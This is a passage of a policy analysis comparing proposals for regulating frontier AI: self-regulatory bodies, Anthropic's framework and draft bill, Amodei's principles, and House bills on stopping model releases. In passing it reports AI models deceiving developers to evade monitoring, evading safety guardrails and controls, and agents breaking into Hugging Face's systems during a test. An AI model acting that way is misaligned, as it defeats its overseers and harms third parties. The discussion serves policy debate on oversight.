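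Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all proposed bodies that could limit access to systems those bodies considered too dangerous. This overstates OpenAI's proposal, because its June blueprint leaves the decision on every public release to the developer. Altman's praise for Hassabis's essay may mean that he has changed his mind about a veto, or only that he liked the rest of it.

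Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, which the Standards Body would revise regularly. Like Warner's definition, this one depends on capability rather than FLOP, so a developer could not be sure whether its model qualified until somebody had run the tests. The tests would cover cyberattack and biological threats. They would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails, neither of which Google's paper mentions. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to do well on them.

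The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of the money. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development, which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) presents as one of the body's main powers. The statute would need to permit this explicitly, because competitors who agree to hold back their products ordinarily risk antitrust liability.

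Hassabis leaves open several decisions that would determine how strong the veto would be. He doesn't say who would declare the tests good enough for the second phase to begin. If the board decides, the companies on it would vote on whether to give up their freedom to release models. He also sets no deadline for the compulsory review and describes no appeal.

### Thomas's rules for the board

Thomas thought the proposals up to July said too little about how the institution would work, and on July 30 he published a fuller design, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). He considers the composition of the board perhaps the most important choice, because the board approves the rules and decides enforcement disputes.

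Independent governors, people with no material business relationship with any member company, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA has 12 independent governors and 10 industry governors. The members would elect the industry governors. In April Thomas wanted a seat for every member company, but he came to think that this would make the board too large and that elected governors would find it harder to push rules favoring one firm. He would still accept a seat for each founding company during a transition if that was politically necessary.

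Elections only partly address the fear that three companies would dominate. If about five developers belonged to the SRO and each had one vote, any three could fill every industry seat under simple majority voting. Either proportional voting or a cap on governors from the same company would fix this.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each independent governor, who would then need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the choice but would not have to confirm it. The first board would have no sitting governors to vote, so Congress would name its independent members or create a committee to select them.

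Double approval should keep out both industry loyalists and people the companies would refuse to deal with. It also lets the industry governors block anyone they expect to be strict. On a board of 12 independent and 10 industry governors, two vacant independent seats would produce a tie, and the industry governors could keep those seats empty by rejecting every candidate. Thomas offers no remedy, but a fairly simple one would be to let the supervising agency fill any seat left vacant for, say, 90 days.

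### Thomas's rules on enforcement and money

An SRO whose members dislike rules has an incentive to write only a few. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency demand a rule on a specific subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. This combines FERC's power to order NERC to propose a standard with the SEC's power to add to or delete from an SRO's rules. According to Thomas, FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC proposes a poor standard. The companies would presumably rather draft a strict rule themselves than have the agency write one.

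The same power could let a politically motivated agency take over the drafting. Thomas would limit the power to the subjects Congress assigned to the SRO, and would require the agency to take public comment on its requests, give reasons for its decisions, and submit to review by the courts.

Models, including those a developer uses only internally, would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. This veto is wider than Hassabis's, which applies to deployment in the US market. In an example from Thomas's April article, a model scores above the threshold on a biological-risk benchmark, so the developer has to submit results from further tests. If those results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or the SRO blocks the release. If the developer releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend it and fine the developer, and the supervising agency can sue if the SRO does nothing.

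The SRO's enforcement staff would audit the developers, and a different group would design the tests. If a company disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a correction. The company could appeal a formal decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency, and then to a federal court. Thomas doesn't say whether a blocked model would stay blocked during the appeals, which could easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier. If the block stays in place, most developers will add the safeguard rather than wait, but if it lapses, a company with good lawyers can release the model while it appeals.

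Thomas would fund the SRO by charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set a minimum and maximum charge as a share of spending on computing, and the supervising agency would approve the budget. This would keep the SRO from depending on a few developers who might threaten to withhold fees. But some of the largest suppliers of computing, including Google, also develop frontier models or own large stakes in companies that do, so the regulator would be less independent of the industry than it first appears.

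### Expertise, speed and rivals who watch each other

The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let a civil servant earn that much. The Great American AI Act caps pay for CAISI's experts at the vice president's salary, which is still far lower. An SRO could pay the market rate and borrow researchers from its members for the committees that draft technical rules. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas similarly argues that existing government systems cannot detect the risks or judge whether a laboratory's safeguards are adequate, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

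The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that an SRO can update its benchmarks as the technology changes while the government keeps the final say. In April, Thomas wanted minor changes, such as new benchmarks, to take effect at once, and the agency would have a set period to suspend them. His July design requires the agency to approve every new rule, so if a new benchmark counts as a rule, the SRO would have to wait for approval each time. Congress could avoid most of this delay by having the agency approve a general duty to test and letting the SRO change the benchmarks within it.

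Thomas also expects rivals to help with enforcement. A rule that is burdensome for one developer may barely affect another, so some member will gain from strict enforcement of any given rule. A company that has already built a strong filter against biological misuse would like its competitors to have to build one. This seems right for rules that affect the companies differently, but it does not help with a precaution that would burden all of them, such as a long delay before every release, because they would share an interest in having no rule. A small group of members would also find it easier to agree among themselves than the thousands of brokers in FINRA.

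Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same flexible hiring, industry funding and quick procedures, but argues that it has repeatedly given these features to SROs and has never given the whole set to a direct regulator. The case for an SRO therefore depends mostly on what Congress is willing to pass. His original point about competition doesn't favor an SRO, because any binding rule protects a careful company from being undercut, whoever writes it.

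### Objections to the design

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three current or former specialists in AI policy, set out five problems with a FINRA-style body in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 23 piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They do not oppose such a body, but they think its design could make it either trusted for decades or useless after its first scandal.

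Nguyen and colleagues worry most about industry funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and the arrangement undermined public trust. The standard safeguard is a board with an independent majority, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that board members' conflicts of interest can shift over time and pull a board away from the public's priorities. They would let industry pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what "safe" means. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology, would carry out the evaluations.

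Thomas's levy would fail their test, since it is still the industry's money. But a developer could not choose another SRO, so the levy avoids one defect of the bond-rating system, in which an issuer could take its business to a more lenient agency. Google's plan has this defect, because each developer would contract with its own auditor. A FARO could assign the auditors instead, which would cost the companies little and remove the auditors' incentive to please them.

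The second problem is secrecy. A body that tests every frontier model before release would hold findings of great value to foreign intelligence services. Google proposes security clearances for the staff, which would let them see secrets but would not settle who controls their findings. Nguyen and colleagues would settle this before the first test. Ratings would be public, detailed findings would go to the developer, and information about dangerous capabilities would be classified. The tests could draw on government intelligence, but government officials would not write them.

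The regulator's access to models is a problem mainly in the voluntary phase of Hassabis's proposal, when a developer could withdraw its model if it disliked the questions. Nguyen and colleagues would bind companies to provide both funding and access for several years, including access to models used internally. Compulsory membership would solve more of the problem if the statute specified what the regulator could inspect.

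They also doubt that allies or the public would trust an industry-funded American body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for assessing effects on rights. Thomas deliberately limits the SRO to catastrophic risks, with good reason, since a body with five subjects may do none of them well. Adding seats for outsiders would be easier than adding subjects. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws on financial history to give SROs a similarly narrow role alongside public oversight.

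The objection about measurement is strongest against Hassabis's second phase, because a veto based on weak tests would block some harmless models and officially approve some dangerous ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a test on one day provides little information about a system that keeps changing, and that early results should be trusted only provisionally. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring before certifying particular models. Google's plan fits this advice because it starts with procedural audits. Hassabis's plan also fits, as long as the voluntary phase lasts until the tests are good enough, but he expects the compulsory phase to follow "quickly" once they are.

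The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also raises a constitutional objection, arguing that FINRA exercises executive power through people who were not appointed as the Constitution requires. On the related rule against handing government power to private bodies, Thomas replies that the agency must approve every SRO rule and can enforce the rules itself. This may not satisfy the foundation, because Thomas wants a board that the president cannot remove, as a protection against political swings, and that independence is close to what the foundation objects to.

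A Cato Institute commentary (2026) suggests a narrower body, noting that writing rules, auditing, investigating and punishing raise different constitutional problems and that an "AI FINRA" tends to combine them all. Independent technical organizations could instead write and update the standards for evaluating models. This would be safer in court, but it would leave enforcement, including the decision to stop a release, to the government. Congress could give the agency full enforcement power from the start, so that the rules would survive if a court struck down the SRO's own penalties.

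### The SEC, Commerce or Energy as supervisor

Google would accept Commerce, Treasury or Energy as the supervising agency, and the Bessent plan named the SEC. Thomas argues that the choice should now depend on expertise, because the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case on the president's power to remove officials. Before that case, the SEC's independence from the president might have decided the matter.

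The SEC has by far the most experience of supervising SROs. It reviews their rules, hears appeals from their decisions and disciplines them when they neglect their duties. But it has neither the technical staff nor the arrangements for classified work to judge a test of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons. It could also end up overseeing OpenAI and Anthropic both as AI developers and as public companies, since both were considering selling shares to the public.

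Hassabis wants the national laboratories to help with testing, and the Energy Department owns most of them. Thomas objects that the department lacks a regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. The laboratories could test models under an agreement with another agency, so their expertise is a weak reason to put the Energy Department in charge.

Thomas settles on Commerce, which already has CAISI, despite the department's habit of promoting industry. In April he had preferred a new agency, but by July he thought that would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. He would move CAISI's pre-release model testing out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator, and turn it into the supervising agency. The institute would keep CAISI's work on standards and foreign models.

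Commerce looks like the best of the three, because it is probably easier to teach technical staff how to supervise an SRO than to teach securities lawyers how to test a model. Whichever agency supervises the SRO will need its own experts, because officials who cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves cannot tell whether the SRO has proposed a strong test or a weak one. An SRO would reduce the number of experts the government has to hire, but the government would still have to compete for some of them while offering government salaries.

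## A government power to stop a release

Of the three companies' June plans, only Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published on June 10, describes in any detail when a government agency could block a model's release or take it down (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic recommends firm duties for developers, such as tests and incident reports, but offers the blocking power as a set of options that lawmakers can combine. In October the company was circulating a draft bill with a narrower power, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a much broader one.

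### The Advanced AI Framework

The duties would apply to large developers and concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the others worse. A developer would test its models for all four and publish a summary of the results. It would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify each year that it had done so. With any materially more capable model, or a comparable one with materially weaker safeguards, it would publish a system card describing the model's tests and capabilities. At least every six months, it would publish a risk report that also covered any substantially riskier models it used only internally. Under Anthropic's standard for this report, someone who reads only the public version should judge the level of risk similarly to someone who has seen everything.

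Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the most capable models and question the company about them, then publish a review in which it says whether it disagrees with the company's estimate of each risk. The company could keep confidential information out of the review but could not otherwise control its contents. This is far more open than Google's plan, which would keep the final audit reports confidential. Anthropic expects some companies to look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

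A developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. That is slow if the report is meant to prompt an emergency order. The House text of the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours for the report, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement when someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

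Fines for skipping an evaluation, a safety framework or an incident report would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global annual revenue. Anthropic does not suggest a percentage. A 1% fine on a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $500 million. A fixed fine of $1 million a day would take more than 16 months to reach that amount.

Anthropic says there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. In the version it describes most fully, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

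- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that its models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more covered models until it corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, with provisional orders or a fast-tracked case available when a catastrophe is imminent. They could also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike.

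The grounds about missing reports and inadequate evaluations are more useful than they look, because officials could enforce them without proving that a model is dangerous. The ground about actual danger is weaker, partly because another suggested safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If government testers with classified data found a danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency could act only if it could also fault the evaluation. A developer that was candid about risk could also supply the evidence for an order against itself. Anthropic would prohibit misleading statements, but estimating risk involves enough judgment that a cautious lawyer could soften an estimate without lying.

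Under the framework, evaluators would have to work "regularly", but none of the enforcement options makes a particular release wait for them to finish. This is looser than the system described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, which says Amodei wants models, like aircraft, to pass technical inspections before they ship. The framework is closer to American car regulation, in which manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator can order a recall. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before anyone outside the company had examined it, unless Congress added a pre-release deadline for the evaluation.

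### Why Anthropic moved beyond transparency

Anthropic had supported state laws that require developers to publicly describe their safety practices. By June it thought that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview. Models could barely write code a few years earlier, but this one had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

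This example supports the change of position fairly well. Publishing information about a model's abilities helps when readers have time to respond. Readers of a report that a model can break into widely used software know to act quickly, but the report doesn't patch the software or delay the release. The evidence about the risks of biological weapons and loss of control is less direct, because Anthropic is extrapolating from progress in other areas.

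Amodei's other reason was that legislation is slow. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Policy, by contrast, "moves very slowly", as Axios quotes him in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted to go beyond the president's June executive order and make testing compulsory, and thought even more aggressive rules might be needed later. If Congress can act only once every several years, it makes some sense to give an agency a power before anyone needs it. That is also a reason to write the limits on the power carefully, because Congress would be just as slow to correct them.

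### The draft bill reported in October

On October 16 Politico reported that Anthropic representatives had been pitching a draft bill to members of Congress. The public knows the text only through press reports. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only when it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from the creation or release of a biological weapon, from a cyberattack, or from a model evading its developer's controls.

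Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine each company and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

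Under the reported wording, the 72-hour deadline would allow an evaluator that discovered a serious problem in the second week of a three-month assessment to wait until the end to report it. The FRONTIER Act also allows 72 hours, but counts them from when the evaluator determines that the risk exists, and requires a faster report if one is practicable.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals in the June framework. The draft contains the framework's tests, disclosures and independent evaluations, but it narrows the government's power to block a release. Automated research is no longer among the causes that could justify a block, and the risk must be imminent rather than "significant". Because the government could block a model only for such a risk, a developer that gave its evaluator too little time might still be fined, but it would no longer face a ban on further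 releases for that reason.

The press accounts also do not mention the random assignment of evaluators. Business Today reports that companies could pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule would prevent a company from paying more for a favorable report, but the company could still hire an evaluator that tends to write favorable reports.

The ban on action by other agencies is clearly a response to events in June, when the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the draft, officials would have needed a judge's approval, which is a reasonable protection against an arbitrary order. But the ban also stops other agencies from acting on dangers the draft leaves out. Chemical weapons are not among the listed causes, so no federal official could suspend a model for giving expert help with a nerve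 agent.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable." He said it was more than other frontier developers had done but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

### Amodei's five principles

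On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them as follows.

1. Developers must assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as for its general release. They must disclose serious incidents caused by their models.
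2. A government agency, or third parties it has approved, must test models and audit developers. If a model poses a risk that society cannot accept, the authorities can stop its release, or its training and use inside the company, under clear procedures.
3. Developers must admit independent evaluators and give them access close to that of an employee.
4. Developers must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
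5. Models above a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security. If they don't, the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

The largest addition compared with the October draft is the power to stop a model for failing a standard. Suppose a standard requires developers to protect the weights of any model that can give expert help with a pathogen, so that a foreign intelligence service would struggle to steal them. An inspector who finds the weights on a poorly protected server can stop the model without predicting who will steal it or how many people will die. Under the October draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. But somebody has to write the standards first, and nobody yet knows what to measure for loss of control.

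The principles would also let the authorities step in at the start of training. Evaluators working inside the company would replace periodic ones, an idea from Amodei's September essay. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. An evaluator inside the company might notice a skipped test that a review of documents would miss.

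Amodei's essay contradicts the draft on state law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei as writing that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also says that complying with the new law should not protect a company from ordinary liability.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of this. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment. It will postpone pretraining again if the improvements are not ready.

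The essay met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Bullock called it very good but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. In a post that Common Dreams reproduces, he says the company has supported only one federal bill, the October draft, which did none of what the essay describes. He suggests that someone write the strong bill and see whether Anthropic supports it in public. That seems a fair test, since Amodei has promised to make advocating for his principles one of his top priorities, and Congress will give him the opportunity in 2027.

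The blogger raises the more practical problem that a company can comply with a duty to report risks without revealing much. Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its own decisions. Embedded evaluators might help, but the developers that promised them have so far given them less than full access, partly to protect intellectual property.

### Two House bills compared

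Congress could write the power to stop a release in two ways. Under a clearance rule, a developer may not release a model until the government has reviewed it. Under a stop-order rule, the developer may release the model unless the government intervenes. The choice matters most when officials are slow, undecided or short of staff, because their inaction blocks a release only under a clearance rule.

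The FRONTIER Act relies on stop orders. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and the House sent it to committee as H.R. 9925. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the time limits and appeals.

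The American AI Security Act is based on a clearance rule with a time limit. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

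| | Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three listed causes | Finding that development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Planned release of a covered model, or of a substantially modified one |
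| Standard of proof | No degree of proof reported | Preliminary determination for a provisional order; written finding with facts and reasons for a final one; burden on the Secretary at a hearing | No finding of danger needed to start a review; no standard reported for the NSA's recommendations |
| Decision-maker | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Secretary of Commerce | NSA, under rules from Commerce |
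| Deadline | 72 hours for the evaluator's report; none reported for the judge | Provisional order expires after 45 days; final order after 90, renewable on a fresh finding | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension; developer may release if the review is late |
| Appeal | None reported; ordinary court appeals would presumably apply | Expedited agency hearing, then the federal district court in Washington and the D.C. Circuit | None reported |

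The FRONTIER Act's trigger resembles the one in Anthropic's draft but may be much easier to meet. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the harm can come later. A model on the market that would help a competent stranger build a biological weapon presents such a risk even if the first attack is a year away. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, so it would help if the sponsors said which reading they intend. The bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

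The Secretary could restrict a model without banning it entirely. An order could apply only to certain users, uses or channels of access, or only until the model had a specified safeguard. In the case of the pathogen, the Secretary could suspend public access while letting vetted laboratories continue to use the model. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to notify the developer and give it an opportunity to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to allow this. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by training the model a little more.

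The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but may overrule that official, so the decision rests with a member of the president's Cabinet. The main protection is the hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. The sponsors' summary doesn't give a standard of proof. If the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" applied, the Secretary would have to show that a material risk probably exists, which is much easier than showing that a catastrophe will probably happen.

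The finding must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the danger, in which case the assessment must use them. This could discourage the Secretary from publishing methods, since a finding without an assessment takes less work and gives the developer less to challenge. Congress could fix this by requiring a technical assessment in every case.

A developer that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act would limit the rest of the government, but only when officials cite imminent catastrophic risk as their grounds for acting. An agency could presumably still act on another legal basis, such as export control.

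The American AI Security Act, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would have the government review every covered model. The NSA would receive information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, and would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, whereas OpenAI's plan would let a developer publish the recommendations it received and then ignore them.

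Both OpenAI and the sponsors would let the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. An overworked NSA might therefore send broad, cautious recommendations on the last day to keep its power over the release. The developer could then face a demand based on very little testing, which is a good reason to add an explicit right to appeal. Without that right, the developer could probably still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but an ordinary lawsuit might outlast the model's commercial life.

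Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him saying the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

A different bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would also have to build the technical means to do so, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That requirement would be useful alongside any of the other bills, because a developer cannot obey an order to suspend a model it cannot reliably switch off.

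### The case for a veto

Without a government veto, the developer makes the final decision when it and the testers disagree about whether a model would help someone start an epidemic. The threat of lawsuits is a weak check on the worst harms, as it is under OpenAI's plan. When a harm would be irreversible and borne mostly by strangers, it seems right for a public authority to make that decision.

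Like any binding rule, a veto would also make it harder for less careful rivals to get ahead of a careful developer. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's delay also gives a rough idea of how much a veto would harm a developer. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last at most 45 days, about as long as Anthropic has chosen to wait. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic postponed training a future model, whereas an order could take away a product that customers already use. Even so, a mistaken order of that length would be expensive for a large developer but would not put it out of business. The American AI Security Act would delay many more models, but for only 30 days, which developers could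 use to finish their own tests.

People who distrust the government also have a reason to want a statute. The events of June showed that officials who fear a model will find a way to restrict it even if Congress has not given them a suitable power. A statute can require officials to give written reasons, put the burden of proof on the government, set an expiry date for any restriction and send the dispute to a judge. These protections are most useful if officials cannot avoid them by choosing another legal basis. For that reason, Anthropic's ban on action by other agencies deserves more sympathy than its list of causes.

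### A threshold that may be too high

Critics of Anthropic's draft object that the government could hardly ever meet the draft's test. Evaluators might show in the laboratory that a model gives real help with a pathogen, yet know of no one planning an attack. An attacker would also need months to do the work, so the developer's lawyers would say that no harm is imminent. By the time investigators found a plot, the plotter would already have the instructions, and suspending the model would not take them back.

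Anthropic could reply that an order can shut down a company's main product, so such orders should be rare. Evaluators, fines and publicity can deal with less serious failings. A clear threshold also makes it harder for an official to punish a company for its politics. The sums are not extreme, because the harm from a successful biological attack or a cyberattack on a power grid could easily exceed them.

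This argument is persuasive about the numbers but not about imminence. In the pathogen case, lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to 10 would change very little, but allowing an order for a present risk, as the FRONTIER Act appears to do, would change the result. Congress could also restore the grounds in the June framework that require no prediction, which would stop a developer from releasing its next model if its evaluator had not had proper access. An agency would probably use those grounds much more often than the emergency power.

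The FRONTIER Act also has a gap, because deaths or damage must arise from a single incident to count as a catastrophic risk. If a model helped a thousand criminals steal $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might well count a thousand incidents and find no catastrophic risk. Excluding such thefts makes sense if Congress wants to leave ordinary crime to the police, but less so if one model is their common cause and suspending it would stop them.

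### Licensing by another name

Opponents of licensing fear that a government veto on releases would amount to licensing. The president's June order states that its voluntary testing framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. He may therefore be reluctant to sign a bill that looks like licensing.

The objection is weak against the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, because a developer would not need approval to release a model and the government would have to justify stopping it. The objection is much stronger against the American AI Security Act, under which a developer must submit its model, wait, and generally do as the NSA recommends. The main difference from an ordinary license is that the developer can release an unreviewed model after 60 days at most. Amodei's fifth principle falls in between. It would work like car regulation if developers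 could certify that they met the standards, but it would be a license if they had to wait for an agency to agree.

Calling something a license does not show that it is a bad idea. The practical objections are that approvals are slow, that large companies can afford them more easily than small ones, and that officials can abuse them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, raises the last two against Amodei's essay. He calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, and says Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. This criticism is unfair to the June framework, which has court enforcement and a rule of equal treatment, but reasonable for the FRONTIER Act, under which a judge reviews the order only after it has taken effect. Requiring a judge's approval first, as Anthropic's draft does, would be safer for the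 companies but could delay action by days in an emergency. The framework's provisional orders, which would lapse unless a court upheld them within a set period, look like the best compromise.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that nobody can reliably tell which models will prove dangerous. They argue that judging models one at a time could therefore amount to "safety-washing", with companies carrying on as before but with official approval. The risk is greatest under a clearance rule. If the government can only issue stop orders, a company has no approval to cite, since the government's inaction may only mean that nobody has looked at the model.

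## The case against all three: voluntary standards, existing law, or a ban

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all want Congress to write new rules for frontier developers. Some opponents think existing law, customers and agreements among the companies can control the danger without them. Others think all three plans are too weak, because each would let companies keep building systems that people may be unable to control.

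### Sector regulators instead of an AI agency

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework for AI, which has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. CNN's Hadas Gold, in *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*, reports that the administration asked Congress to rely on sector regulators rather than create a single rule-making body for AI. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the administration also warned against vague standards and open-ended liability.

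Sector regulation makes sense where the danger comes from a particular use. The Food and Drug Administration already knows how to judge software that reads X-rays. A new AI agency would have to learn how, and the software's makers would have to satisfy a second regulator.

Existing law is a poor fit for weapons assistance or loss of control. If someone uses a general-purpose model to design a pathogen, the only parties involved may be the developer and a customer, with no hospital, bank or other regulated business. Internal deployment is even harder to cover, because the developer may not be selling anything. Congress could give an existing agency responsibility for frontier models, but that would be close to OpenAI's plan for CAISI.

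The framework would also have Congress preempt state laws on how developers build models. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. If Congress displaced these duties without replacing them, frontier developers would have fewer binding obligations than they have now. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said the proposals offered "no path to accountability" for harms.

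### Markets and legal liability

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, wrote on September 15 that companies already have a strong incentive to make their models safe and align them with what users want, because people will not want agents that ignore their instructions or act against their intentions. He considers market incentives and legal liability the best guardrails, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *回应安全担忧 AI巨头推动设立自律监管机构*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that market forces were enough. Taha reports in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that Huang also said the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science".

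Zuckerberg is right about failures that harm an agent's own users. An agent that deletes its user's files will lose customers, and its developer will hear about it quickly. But an attacker who wants to break into a power company also wants an agent that follows instructions. The market protects outsiders like the power company only if enough customers care about them, or if harming them damages the developer's reputation.

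The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a problem for this argument, because a breach can hurt a company's reputation only after somebody discovers it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, so there was no dissatisfied user to complain. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

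Liability should help here, because victims can sue even if they were never customers. It has the same weaknesses as under OpenAI's plan, and Zuckerberg's position relies on it more, since without compulsory tests a plaintiff may have no official finding to use. For liability to replace regulation, developers would have to expect to pay for most of the damage from a catastrophe. That probably means compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Both would need new legislation, and the White House has warned against open-ended liability.

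Officials are nevertheless starting to use existing law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the commission will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The task force led by Jay Clayton is also considering how existing liability law might apply.

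Deception law is useful against a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have, but much less useful against one that never promised a safeguard. If the commission punishes only broken promises, company lawyers will advise their companies to make fewer promises.

### The laboratories' own standards body

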